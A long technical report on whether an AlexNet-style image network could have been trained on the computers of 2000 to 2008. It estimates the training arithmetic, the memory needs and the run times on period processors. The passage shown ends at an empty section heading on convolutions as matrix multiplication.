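# Could a network like AlexNet have been trained on the computers of 2000 to 2008?

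## What was AlexNet, and what does it mean to ask whether it could have come earlier?

AlexNet is an artificial neural network that labels the contents of photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. They entered it under the team name SuperVision in the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual image recognition contest, and won by a wide margin. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a short history from the Computer History Museum, reports that almost no leading computer vision papers used neural networks before that result and nearly all of them did afterwards.

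Most of AlexNet's ingredients were old. Researchers had published the training method by the mid-1980s, and in the 1990s banks read handwritten cheques with networks of the same type, which Yann LeCun had developed at Bell Labs. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers, or weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million, as Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (Understanding AI, 2024). Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards. If size was most of the difference, and two consumer cards could handle that size in 2012, the computers of 2000 to 2008 might have handled it more slowly, or might not have been able to handle it at all.

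### The contest and the network

The contest gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested their programs on pictures whose labels the organisers kept back. A program could make five guesses per picture, and the top-5 error rate is the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team based mainly at the University of Tokyo. ImageNet's official results page lists the runner-up's entry as a weighted sum of several classifiers, each using hand-designed image features. The organisers later found that SuperVision, the AlexNet team, beat the runner-up in nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

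The 15.3% came from combining the predictions of seven networks. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that a single network scored 18.2% and that averaging the predictions of five similar networks gave 16.4%. Adding two more networks, which the team had first trained on a much larger collection of 15 million images, lowered the error to 15.3%. One training run therefore gave 18.2%, which is still eight points better than the runner-up and is the relevant figure when estimating how much computation a run required.

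AlexNet has eight layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a function. AlexNet's function returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive one unchanged. A small test network using this function reached a given accuracy on the training images six times faster than one using the S-shaped function that was then standard. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each applies the same small filters across the whole image. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and covering three colour channels, which move across a 224-by-224-pixel image four pixels at a time. The next four layers have 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. The last three layers are fully connected, so every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units, and the final 1,000 outputs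 are the probabilities the network assigns to the 1,000 categories.

The two types of layer make very different demands on a computer. Multiplying out the filter sizes gives about 2.3 million weights for the five convolutional layers, under 4% of the total, but the network reuses each of those weights at many positions, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. The fully connected layers hold nearly all the weights and use each one once per image. Removing any of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about two percentage points, so a group short of computing power would have lost accuracy by dropping one.

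Training begins with random weights. The computer runs an image through the layers from first to last (the forward pass) and compares the resulting probabilities with the correct label to measure the error. It then works back from the last layer to the first (the backward pass), calculating for every weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. This calculation is called backpropagation, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe it in their contest slides as "just repeated application of the chain rule", the rule in calculus for differentiating one function inside another. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each step improves the network very little, so the computer has to repeat the process an enormous number of times.

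AlexNet was trained on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which processed images in minibatches of 128 and changed the network's weights once per minibatch. The run lasted roughly 90 epochs, or passes through the 1.2 million training images. That makes 108 million image presentations and, at 128 images per change, about 840,000 changes to the weights. Training took five to six days, or around 230 images a second. The images within a minibatch are independent of one another, so several processors can share them. The weight changes have to happen in order, because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced, and this soon limits how much time can be saved by spreading the job over many slower machines.

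### From operations to days

We can compare this job with the capacity of older machines by measuring both in operations. An operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Much of the work in a neural network is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, which counts as two operations. Engineers rate processors in billions (GFLOP/s) or trillions (TFLOP/s) of operations per second.

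A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second that it could perform if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Real programs fall short of it. The arithmetic units wait for numbers to arrive from memory, or for another processor to finish its share, or they idle because the programmer has not arranged the work to suit the chip. The rate that a program actually gets is the sustained rate, and the sustained rate divided by the peak rate is the utilisation. The length of a training run then follows:

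time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak rate × utilisation)

The AlexNet run took roughly 4.7 × 10^17 operations over five and a half days, or 475,200 seconds. That is a sustained rate of about 1 TFLOP/s for the pair of cards, or half a TFLOP/s each. A machine that sustains a tenth of the combined rate needs 55 days for the same run, and one that sustains a hundredth needs 550.

Three of the four inputs are fairly easy to establish. The network and the data determine the number of operations, and the number of chips and their peak rates are on record. Utilisation is the most likely source of error, because it depends on the programmer's skill as well as on the chip. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever recalled that his main doubt about the project had been whether there would be enough computing power for a convincing result, and that the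 doubt lifted when Krizhevsky wrote "insanely fast" code for the graphics cards. The cards were already on sale, and Krizhevsky's code increased the fraction of their peak rate that a neural network could use.

Utilisation also tends to fall as the number of chips rises, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging results, so doubling the chips seldom halves the training time. The formula leaves out memory, so a machine can be fast enough by this calculation and still have too little memory to hold the network.

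### Possible, affordable, practicable

"Could it have come earlier?" runs together at least three questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

A training run was *possible* if some machine in the world could have finished it within a few years, which is a generous limit. It was *affordable* if an ordinary research group, such as a professor with some students and a normal grant, could have paid for the machine or for time on it. It was *practicable* if that group could have repeated the run often enough to do research.

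A supercomputer at a national laboratory might have trained the network in an afternoon. That would settle the first question, but it wouldn't help a group with no access to the machine. A student could afford a cheap desktop computer and leave it running for three years, but would get only one result. If the initial weights or the step size turned out to be badly chosen, the next result would take another three years.

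Practicability matters because a network like this takes repeated training runs to get right. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it before it beat the competition. One machine can complete about 60 runs in a year if each takes six days, but only six if each takes 60 days. If each run takes two years, a doctoral student might finish two before having to write a thesis.

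What people did at a given date is also a poor guide to what they could have done. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards in a bedroom, far below the limit of the world's hardware in 2012. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* examines how large a training run would have been feasible that year for a team with a far bigger budget. There could have been a similar gap between what was feasible and what was done in 2004, so the absence of an AlexNet that year does not by itself show that the hardware ruled one out.

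### The rival explanations

The usual explanation for the delay, which Hinton has given many times, is that computers were far too slow. *A brief history of deep learning*, a set of university lecture slides by Gao, reproduces Hinton's list of what had gone wrong with neural networks in earlier decades: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, "our computers were millions of times too slow", researchers set the initial weights "in a stupid way", and they used the wrong type of non-linearity (the simple function inside each unit). Hinton gave smaller numbers in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course, where he said computers had been thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small.

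Hinton did not offer either figure as a measurement, but the difference between them matters. A machine a thousand times slower than the two graphics cards of 2012 would need about 15 years for the AlexNet run, and one a million times slower would need about 15,000. Both are impractical, but the lecture is about why researchers gave up on backpropagation in the late 1990s, and computers kept getting faster after that. If the gap was a thousandfold in 1998 and shrank by a steady percentage each year until it closed in 2012, it would have been about thirtyfold in 2005, and the run would have taken a little under six months. If the gap was a millionfold in 1998, the run would still have taken 15 years in 2005. This is only an illustration, but it shows that Hinton's list, taken at face value, is compatible with almost any answer for the years 2000 to 2008.

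Other statements that put a number or a date on the shortfall have the same limitation. The founder of Thinking Machines, which built highly parallel computers in the 1980s and early 1990s, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that people tried neural networks on them, but that the machines were "thousands of times too slow". Lee argues in Understanding AI that LeCun could not have trained so large a network in the early 1990s because he had no chip as powerful as a 2012 graphics processor, and that even with a big enough supercomputer he would have lacked the labelled images. Both judgements seem right, as far as anyone can check them, but neither is about 2005.

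The AlexNet paper discusses the years in question but gives no number. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that convolutional networks had "still been prohibitively expensive to apply in large scale to high-resolution images", which is a claim about affordability. They said the size of their own network was limited mainly by the memory of the cards and by "the amount of training time that we are willing to tolerate", and the second of these limits is a matter of practicability. They do not claim in the passage that no earlier machine could have done the job. Hinton's lecture similarly ends by calling the obstacle "a practical limitation not a theoretical one". In an article in Communications of the ACM, LeCun also attributed the success of a related method to very fast machines and very large datasets, which researchers had only recently gained access to.

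The opposing explanation is that adequate machines existed but hardly anyone tried. It circulates mostly in informal discussion, but Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville support a milder version in the chapter *Convolutional Networks* of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). They suggest that the main barriers to neural networks may have been psychological, and that practitioners "did not make a serious effort" to use the networks because they did not expect them to work. Their evidence is that large fully connected networks now perform reasonably well on many tasks, even with the datasets and activation functions of the years when people believed such networks did not work.

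That evidence does not fully support the bold version of the claim. The textbook's comparison uses old data and old functions on modern hardware, so it is evidence against the idea that data or functions were the obstacle, but it does not show whether the old machines were fast enough. The textbook also qualifies its claim with "it may be", and it mentions a point in favour of the other side: convolutional networks may have done better than other types because they needed less computation, which let researchers run more experiments.

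Disbelief in neural networks was widespread. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method called support vector machines, bet a colleague at Bell Labs that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks trained with backpropagation. According to the prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, the leading computer vision conference once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. A young researcher aware of this disbelief had little reason to tie up a department's computers for months training a large neural network.

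Sutskever holds a position between the two. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that "the ideas were all there" but that the field lacked labelled data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would work. He also said it had been "pretty rational" for sceptics to conclude that neural networks were going nowhere, since they were not the best method for almost anything at the time. If he is right, slow hardware and lack of effort are hard to separate as causes, because slow machines kept the results weak and weak results gave people no reason to assemble faster machines.

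## How much arithmetic and memory did the training take?

The figure of 4.7 × 10^17 operations for the AlexNet run comes from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which estimates the arithmetic used to train a number of well-known AI systems. OpenAI used two methods. One multiplies the number of operations a network performs on each image by the number of images. The other multiplies the training time by the rate at which the chips probably ran. Krizhevsky and his co-authors published enough detail for both, so each result can be checked against the other.

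### Counting the operations

The forward pass takes 724 million multiply-adds per image, according to Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), whose *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* is a survey of hardware for such networks. OpenAI's formula rounds this to 0.75 billion. It then doubles the number, because a multiply-add is two operations, and triples it to cover the backward pass:

1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 operations

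The printed factors multiply to 4.9 × 10^17, but the published total matches the product calculated with the unrounded 724 million. OpenAI seems to have rounded that factor only for display.

Training took about 4.4 billion operations per image, which is 4.7 × 10^17 operations divided by 108 million image presentations. A minibatch of 128 images took about 560 billion operations, and the two graphics cards processed one in a little over half a second.

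The factor of three arises because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the forward pass, each layer's inputs are multiplied by its weights once. In the backward pass, the program calculates how the error depends on each of the layer's weights, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on each of the layer's inputs, so that it can adjust the weights of the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many multiply-adds as the forward pass. *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks* (Hobbhahn and Sevilla, 2021) derives this two-to-one ratio and checks it by running measuring software on several networks. The software miscounted some operations, which Hobbhahn and Sevilla tried to correct for, and the results were close to the predicted ratio.

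The ratio does not hold for the first layer, which can skip the second job because its inputs are the photograph's pixels and there is no earlier layer to adjust. The first layer does about 15% of AlexNet's forward arithmetic, so tripling the whole count overstates the total by about 5%. The operation count also leaves out updating the weights. By the rule in the AlexNet paper, an update takes about six operations per weight, but it happens only once per minibatch, so it adds less than 0.1%.

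The operation count also omits the normalisation and pooling steps between the layers, which is a slightly larger omission. Normalisation scales down a unit's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same spot, and pooling shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Thoma (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, puts the two normalisation steps at about 15 million operations per image, or 1% of the forward pass. Their share of the running time is larger because they move a lot of data for each operation. Warden, in *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning*, reproduces measurements in which the convolutional and fully connected layers took 95% of AlexNet's running time on a graphics card and 89% on an ordinary processor. An estimate for an ordinary processor based only on the operation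 count could therefore be about a tenth too low.

### Timing the cards

The GTX 580 has a peak rate of 1.58 TFLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33%:

2 cards × 1.58 TFLOP/s × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 operations

This is within about 6% of the count, but the agreement is partly luck. OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilisation for graphics cards, based on its own experience, and nobody had measured the figure on Krizhevsky's program. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* reports utilisations between 30% and 75% for convolutional networks on single cards, which would put the AlexNet run between 4.5 × 10^17 and 11 × 10^17 operations. OpenAI warns that the timing method can easily be off by a factor of two.

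For later runs of nearly the same network, the timing method gives inconsistent operation counts. Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, trained a close variant for 90 epochs on a single Nvidia K20 card in 98 hours. OpenAI's figure of 3.5 TFLOP/s for that card and the same 33% utilization give 4.1 × 10^17 operations, again near the count. But Krizhevsky also cites another group's program, which took 227 hours to train AlexNet for 90 epochs on a GeForce Titan, a card of the same generation and if anything faster. The timing method would give that run more than twice as many operations, although the arithmetic was practically the same.

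The operation count is therefore the better estimate of the job's size, and the timing is more useful for working out how efficiently the cards ran. Dividing the counted operations by what the cards could have done at their peak rate gives a utilisation of 31% for the two GTX 580s and 37% for the K20. An unusually good programmer achieved these figures on hardware that suited the task. Another group could easily have fallen short of them, as the program that took 227 hours shows.

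Other published counts differ somewhat. The contest slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* give 630 million connections, where a connection is one weight applied at one place in the image and so requires one multiply-add. That would make the run 4.1 × 10^17 operations. Part of the gap depends on whether a count includes multiplications by the zeros that programs usually fill in where a filter extends past the edge of an image. *Kraken* (2021), a paper on a chip design for neural networks, lists 670 million multiply-adds for the convolutional layers with these zeros and 616 million without them. This accounts for a little over half of the gap, and the slides have no breakdown that would explain the rest.

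The online textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* from Dive into Deep Learning gives a higher estimate of 6.5 × 10^17, using a round figure of one billion multiply-adds per image. The difference may come from how Krizhevsky divided the network between his cards. In three of the layers, the filters on each card took input only from the half of the previous layer on the same card. Connecting those layers fully, as many later versions of AlexNet do, would raise the total to about 1.13 billion multiply-adds per image, by the same arithmetic as in the table below.

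The published counts range from 4.1 × 10^17 to 6.5 × 10^17 operations. A machine that would need 100 days for 4.7 × 10^17 operations would need 87 days at the low end and 138 at the high end. This range is smaller than the uncertainty about how efficiently an older machine would have run.

### Where the weights and the arithmetic are

The operation count for each layer follows from its size. In the second convolutional layer, for example, each filter is 5 pixels square and covers 48 channels, so it has 1,200 weights. The layer's 256 filters have 307,200 weights. The layer applies every filter at 27 × 27 = 729 positions, so it performs 224 million multiply-adds, or 448 million operations, on each image. The first fully connected layer has 9,216 inputs and 4,096 units, so it has 37.7 million weights. It uses each weight once per image, which takes 75 million operations.

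The table does the same for every layer. The weights and operations agree with the per-layer figures in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015), and the other two columns follow from the layer sizes.

| Layer | Weights | Uses of each weight per image | Operations per image (forward pass) | Share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 35,000 | 3,025 | 211 million | 15% |
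| Convolutional 2 | 307,000 | 729 | 448 million | 31% |
| Convolutional 3 | 885,000 | 169 | 299 million | 21% |
| Convolutional 4 | 664,000 | 169 | 224 million | 15% |
| Convolutional 5 | 442,000 | 169 | 150 million | 10% |
| Fully connected 1 | 37.7 million | 1 | 75 million | 5% |
| Fully connected 2 | 16.8 million | 1 | 34 million | 2% |
| Fully connected 3 | 4.1 million | 1 | 8 million | 1% |
| All layers | 61 million | | 1.45 billion | 100% |

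The five convolutional layers do 92% of the arithmetic with 4% of the weights, so they suit any machine that can multiply quickly. The fully connected layers depend much more on memory. If the program handles one image at a time, the processor has to fetch 58.6 million weights and uses each for only one multiply-add. Han and colleagues cite figures for chips with 45-nanometre features, a technology of about 2008, in which reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules of energy and multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7. Minibatches largely solve this problem, since the processor can fetch a weight once and apply it to all 128 images.

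### The memory budget

Thoma counted 60,965,224 weights in AlexNet and checked the figure against a downloadable copy of the network. Each weight was a 32-bit number, which occupies four bytes, so the weights took up 244 MB. The backward pass calculates one number for every weight, called its gradient, and the gradients took up another 244 MB. Training also used momentum, which means that each change to a weight was 0.9 times the previous change plus a new step based on the current gradient and a small pull towards zero. The program therefore had to store the previous change for every weight, which took up a further 244 MB.

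The remaining memory depends on the size of the minibatch. A weight's gradient depends on the input that the weight multiplied, so the program has to keep the layers' outputs, called activations, after the forward pass has used them. Rhu, Gimelshein and colleagues (2016), in *vDNN*, a study of memory use in training, note that each layer's inputs must stay available until the backward pass returns to that layer. The layer sizes listed in the AlexNet slides add up to 622,312 units, each with one output per image.

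| Contents | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 61 million × 4 bytes | 244 MB |
| Gradients | the same | 244 MB |
| Momentum | the same | 244 MB |
| Images in the minibatch | 224 × 224 × 3 × 128 × 4 bytes | 77 MB |
| Activations | 622,312 × 128 × 4 bytes | 319 MB |
| Total | | 1,128 MB |

The slides may undercount the first layer. They list 253,440 units, but Thoma's figures of 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions give 290,400. Using the larger count would raise the sum to 659,272, closer to the AlexNet team's figure of 650,000 for the whole network, but would add only 19 MB of memory.

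The total of 1.1 GB is this report's estimate, and it leaves out two things that a straightforward program would store. The first is the output of the normalisation and pooling steps, about 288 MB for a minibatch. The second comes from the backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on every activation. If the program keeps all of those results, they take up about 607 MB, as much as the activations and the normalised and pooled outputs together. Including both brings the total to about 2.0 GB. A program can use less by reusing the same memory from layer to layer, as the one that Rhu and colleagues tested did.

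According to the AlexNet slides, the actual run used about 2 GB on each of the two cards and around 5 GB of the computer's main memory. The cards' combined total of about 4 GB was roughly twice the fuller budget. Part of the difference is that both cards needed a copy of the images, and the program copied the next minibatch to them while they were still training on the current one. Together, these add about 230 MB. The rest was probably working space and duplicated data, but the slides do not itemise it.

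The network did not inherently need 4 GB. Rhu and colleagues report that training AlexNet took 1.1 GB with the software of 2016. That is close to the total in the table, but the match is somewhat accidental. They attribute 81% of the memory to the convolutional part of the network, while in the table the fully connected weights, with their gradients and momentum, take up more than 60%. Both totals are still well below the 3 GB on a single GTX 580. The AlexNet paper says that the team divided the network between two cards because it was too big for one, which was presumably true of the program they used.

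The 5 GB of main memory looks more like a convenience than a necessity. While the cards trained on one minibatch, the CPU cropped and recoloured the images for a later one and loaded another from the 27 GB of compressed photographs on disk. A decoded image of 256 by 256 pixels, at one byte per colour value, occupies about 200 kilobytes. The reported 5 GB would hold about 25,000 of these images, or nearly 200 minibatches, but a queue of three or four minibatches would have kept the cards supplied.

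A machine without a graphics card might also need memory for rearranging a layer's input. The fastest multiplication routines for ordinary processors work on tables of numbers, so, as Warden explains, programmers often rearrange a convolutional layer's input into a table with one column for each patch of the image that a filter will cover. The patches overlap, so the table repeats the same values many times. In AlexNet's second layer, the table is 25 times the size of the input, or 7 MB for one image and about 900 MB for a minibatch of 128. The program can build the table for one image, use it and write the next one over it, so it never needs the full 900 MB, which few machines of the early 2000s could have spared.

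### What was essential and what was a choice

The training could have used much less memory. The easiest way to reduce it is to run the minibatch of 128 images through the network in pieces and add up the gradients before changing any weights. Rhu and colleagues mention this as a standard way to train a network that does not fit in a graphics card's memory. With pieces of 16 images, the parts of the fuller budget that depend on the minibatch shrink from about 1.3 GB to 160 MB, and the total falls from 2.0 GB to 0.9 GB. The network learns the same thing, apart from rounding, but training is slower because the processor has to fetch the fully connected weights eight times as often.

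A further 244 MB can go without affecting the result. The program doesn't need a separate store for the gradients if it adds each one directly to the momentum as soon as it has calculated it. That leaves about 650 MB, most of which is weights and momentum. (On a graphics card with very little memory, the activations can also wait in the computer's main memory until the backward pass needs them. Rhu and colleagues reduced AlexNet's average use of card memory by up to 89% in this way, though over a much faster link between card and computer than machines had in 2005.)

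A group could also have saved the same memory by updating the weights after every 16 images instead of accumulating the gradients over 128. Increasing the minibatch size is riskier than reducing it. In Krizhevsky's 2014 experiments, the network's first guess was wrong for 42.3% of images with minibatches of 128 and 43.3% with minibatches of 1,024.

The fully connected layers could also have been made narrower, but the network would have been less accurate. Han and colleagues compare the full network with one whose layers were cut down to 13.8 million weights in total. Most of that cut must have come from the fully connected layers, because the convolutional layers have only 2.3 million weights. The top-5 error rose substantially, from 19.7% to 23.2%, but was still below the 26.2% of the contest's runner-up. With the other savings, a network of this size would fit in about 270 MB. Narrowing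 the layers would barely shorten the training, however, because all three fully connected layers together account for only 8% of the arithmetic.

Han and colleagues' method cuts AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy, but it would not have helped a group that was short of memory or time. It first trains the full network, then removes the weakest connections and retrains the rest. The retraining took 173 hours on a card that had trained the original in 75. GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, is better evidence that most of AlexNet's weights were unnecessary, since it had 7 million from the start and made fewer errors. But its design came later and used about twice as much arithmetic per image.

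The 32-bit numbers are harder to classify. Storing everything in 16 bits would halve the memory, but Epoch AI notes that researchers rarely trained networks that way before 2019. A group in 2005 would have had to work out for itself how to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, on processors with no fast 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. It might just as easily have used 64-bit numbers, as much scientific software did at the time, which would have doubled every figure in the budget.

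The arithmetic is harder to reduce than the memory. It depends on the number of filters, the size of the images and the number of epochs, and cutting any of these is likely to affect accuracy. Training took 90 epochs partly because it used dropout. To keep the network from memorising the training set, dropout switches off a random half of the units in the first two fully connected layers each time the network sees an image. The AlexNet paper says that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, and that without it the network overfitted substantially, doing much better on the training images than on new ones.

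Reducing the number of filters was a better trade-off. The AlexNet team also trained a version on one card, with half as many filters in the first four convolutional layers and the remaining layers at full width. Its top-5 error was only 1.2 percentage points higher. Based on the layer sizes, this smaller network needs about 392 million multiply-adds per image, or 54% of the full network's total. The paper reports that the two-card network trained slightly faster than the one-card network, which is consistent with a single card doing a little more than half of the full network's work. Over 90 epochs, the smaller network would need about 2.5 × 10^17 operations. Later training methods reduced the arithmetic much further, but this saving was available within AlexNet's own design. A group in 2005 could have used it to cut training time nearly in half and still reached an accuracy that would have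 won the 2012 contest comfortably.

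## How long would one ordinary computer have taken?

A good PC bought in 2000 would have taken about eleven years to train AlexNet once. One bought in 2003 would have taken a little over two years, and one bought in 2007 would have taken four to six months. These estimates assume a well-written program, and a poorly written one could easily have taken several times as long on the same machine.

| Processor | Peak rate, 32-bit numbers (GFLOP/s) | Matrix-multiplication rate (GFLOP/s) | Typical memory | Price of a PC | Days for one run |
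|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III, 1 GHz (2000) | 4 | 1.8 | 128–512 MB | $1,300 | 3,000–4,400 |
| Pentium 4, 3 GHz (2003) | 12 | 9 | 512 MB–1 GB | $1,500 | 600–1,500 |
| Dual-core Opteron, 2.2 GHz (2005) | 17.6 | 15 | 1–4 GB | $3,000 | 360–1,000 |
| Four-core Core 2, 2.4 GHz (2007) | 76.8 | 68 | 2–4 GB | $1,200 | 80–230 |

The lower number of days assumes the processor trains the network as fast as it multiplies large tables of numbers, which is close to its top speed. The higher number assumes a utilisation of 31%, about what a 2015 program reached when training AlexNet on an ordinary processor.

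The peak rate of each core is its clock speed multiplied by the number of operations it can do per clock cycle. *Exploiting the Performance of 32 bit Floating Point Arithmetic* (Langou, Langou and colleagues) reports that the Pentium III can do four operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers. The Pentium 4 and each Opteron core can also do four, and each Core 2 core can do eight.

The multiplication rates are estimates, scaled from published timings of the same or closely related chips. Most of the timings come from the developers of ATLAS, a free matrix-multiplication library. Clint Whaley's *SSE numbers* reports 0.92 GFLOP/s on a 500 MHz Pentium III, which scales to 1.84 GFLOP/s at 1 GHz. His *comparitive x86 timings* reports 0.76 GFLOP/s for a 1 GHz Pentium III working on 64-bit numbers. Langou and colleagues found 32-bit multiplication 2.1 times as fast on that type of chip, which gives a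 more cautious estimate of 1.6 GFLOP/s.

For the three later processors, ATLAS's timings page gives 64-bit rates of 77% to 89% of the peak, and the table assumes that the 32-bit rates reach about the same share. Clint Whaley's *MKL5.0 vs. ATLAS 3.2.1 & 3.3.0 on 1.5Ghz P4* (April 2001) reports a slightly lower share for 32-bit work on a Pentium 4, with 3.9 to 4.1 GFLOP/s on the largest matrices, or about two-thirds of that chip's peak. ATLAS improved afterwards, and it was not the fastest library available. Nawrocki, a user of Intel's support forum, put two rival libraries at about 85% of the peak.

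The price listed for the Pentium III is that of an Athlon, a rival chip, at the same clock speed. *Timing roundup (P4, IA64, Athlon)*, another message from the ATLAS developers, quotes prices from the PC maker Gateway of $1,269 for the Athlon machine with 256 MB of memory and $2,109 for a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4. The other prices and the memory sizes are rough estimates, but they are good enough to show that a student or a small research group could have afforded any machine in the table.

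### Vector instructions

Most of the Pentium III's peak rate comes from SSE (Streaming SIMD Extensions), a set of instructions that Intel introduced with the chip in 1999. A processor does arithmetic on numbers held in registers, a few storage slots next to the arithmetic units. SSE added eight registers that each hold four 32-bit numbers, and a single SSE instruction can add or multiply four pairs of numbers at once. This suits neural networks well, because training consists almost entirely of applying the same multiply-and-add to long rows of numbers.

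In practice, SSE made multiplying tables a little over twice as fast on the Pentium III. Intel's *Streaming SIMD Extensions* (1999) reports a speedup of about 2.1 times for two 6-by-6 tables. The gain was similar for large tables. *General Matrix-Matrix Multiplication using SIMD features of the PIII* (Aberdeen and Baxter, 2000, posted online in 2019) compares an SSE routine, Emmerald, with the ATLAS of the time, which did not yet use SSE. On a 450 MHz Pentium III, ATLAS reached 0.375 GFLOP/s and Emmerald 0.89. At the same rates per clock cycle, a 1 GHz chip would need 18 years with ATLAS, or about eight with Emmerald, for the multiplication alone in the AlexNet run.

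The gain was larger on the Pentium 4. *Timing roundup* reports that the 1.5 GHz chip multiplied at about 1.07 GFLOP/s without vector instructions, roughly a quarter of its later speed with SSE.

Compiling ordinary C code was not enough to reach this speed. *Timing roundup* notes that the standard Linux compiler produced code for the ordinary floating-point unit, so training loops written in C and compiled with it would have left the vector unit idle. A researcher could instead do the arithmetic with a library that contained hand-written SSE code. By the spring of 2001, both ATLAS and Intel's MKL offered this for the Pentium 4.

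The program also had to use 32-bit numbers. An SSE register holds only two 64-bit numbers, and the Pentium III had no vector instructions for them. In *92¢ /MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2000, posted online in 2019), Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards trained a network of 1.73 million weights to recognise printed Japanese characters and found 32 bits sufficient in all their experiments. With 64-bit numbers, their training ran less than half as fast. A group that used 64 bits, as was usual in scientific programming, would have doubled its training time for no benefit.

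### Reusing numbers instead of fetching them

Vector instructions help only if the processor receives numbers fast enough, and main memory is far too slow to supply them. Processors therefore keep recently used numbers in a cache, a small and fast memory on the chip. The 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 that Whaley tested had a 256 KB cache, while AlexNet's weights occupy 244 MB.

Multiplying two tables lets the processor do many operations for each number it fetches. If the first table has M rows and K columns and the second has K rows and N columns, the product takes 2MNK operations on only MK + KN + MN numbers. For square tables with 1,000 rows, that is two billion operations on three million numbers. A tuned library cuts the tables into blocks small enough for the cache and finishes with one block before fetching the next. Emmerald applies the same idea to the registers. It loads four numbers from a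 row of one table, uses them against five columns of the other, and keeps the five running totals in registers until the end. Goto and van de Geijn's *Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication* describes this approach in general form and reports near-peak rates on a wide range of processors.

Plain code wastes most of this opportunity. Aberdeen and colleagues found that Emmerald was 8 times as fast as the textbook method of three nested loops on tables with 64 rows, and 29 times as fast on tables with 672 rows. The difference is greater for the larger tables because, unlike the smaller ones, they do not fit in the cache.

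A neural network offers the same opportunity only if the program handles several images together. If the program updates the weights after every image, as many did in that period, the convolutional layers don't slow down much, because they reuse each weight at many positions in a single image. But for the fully connected layers, the forward pass has to read all 58.6 million weights from memory. The backward pass has to read them again, write the new values, and read and write the momentum. That makes five transfers of 234 MB, or about 1.2 GB, for every image.

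A typical office computer of about 2007, described in the lecture slides *Use of GPUs in Dense Linear Algebra*, had a 1.86 GHz Core 2 Duo and 1 GB of memory, and could transfer at most 5.3 GB per second. At that rate, moving the 1.2 GB of weight data for each image takes 0.22 seconds. Over 108 million image presentations, this weight traffic alone would take 275 days. If the two cores multiply at 89% of their peak, the share that ATLAS reports for the Core 2, all the arithmetic for an image takes only 0.17 seconds, of which the fully connected layers account for 0.013 seconds. Updating the weights takes six operations per weight for every image, which adds 8% to the total arithmetic and is no longer negligible.

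A minibatch of 128 spreads these transfers over 128 images, which cuts the time they take to under 2 milliseconds per image. Much smaller batches would get most of this benefit. The Core 2 Duo can do about 20 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 32-bit number. In the forward pass, each image uses that number in one multiply-add, which is two operations, so about ten images are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Processing a minibatch in pieces of 16 to save memory would therefore still be reasonably fast.

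For the same reason, a 2005 timing of a Pentium 4 training a network one example at a time is a poor guide to how fast the chip could have trained it with minibatches.

In a fully connected layer the whole calculation becomes three table multiplications. Let X hold the layer's inputs, with one row per image, and let W hold the weights, with one row per unit. Let D hold the calculated effect of each of the layer's sums on the error, again with one row per image. Then:

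- the layer's sums are X times W transposed (that is, with rows and columns exchanged);
- the effect of the layer's inputs on the error, which the previous layer needs, is D times W;
- the gradient of the weights, already added up over the minibatch, is D transposed times X.

Aberdeen and colleagues trained their network this way and credited the method to a paper from 1997, so it was available throughout the period.

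### Turning a convolution into a matrix multiplication

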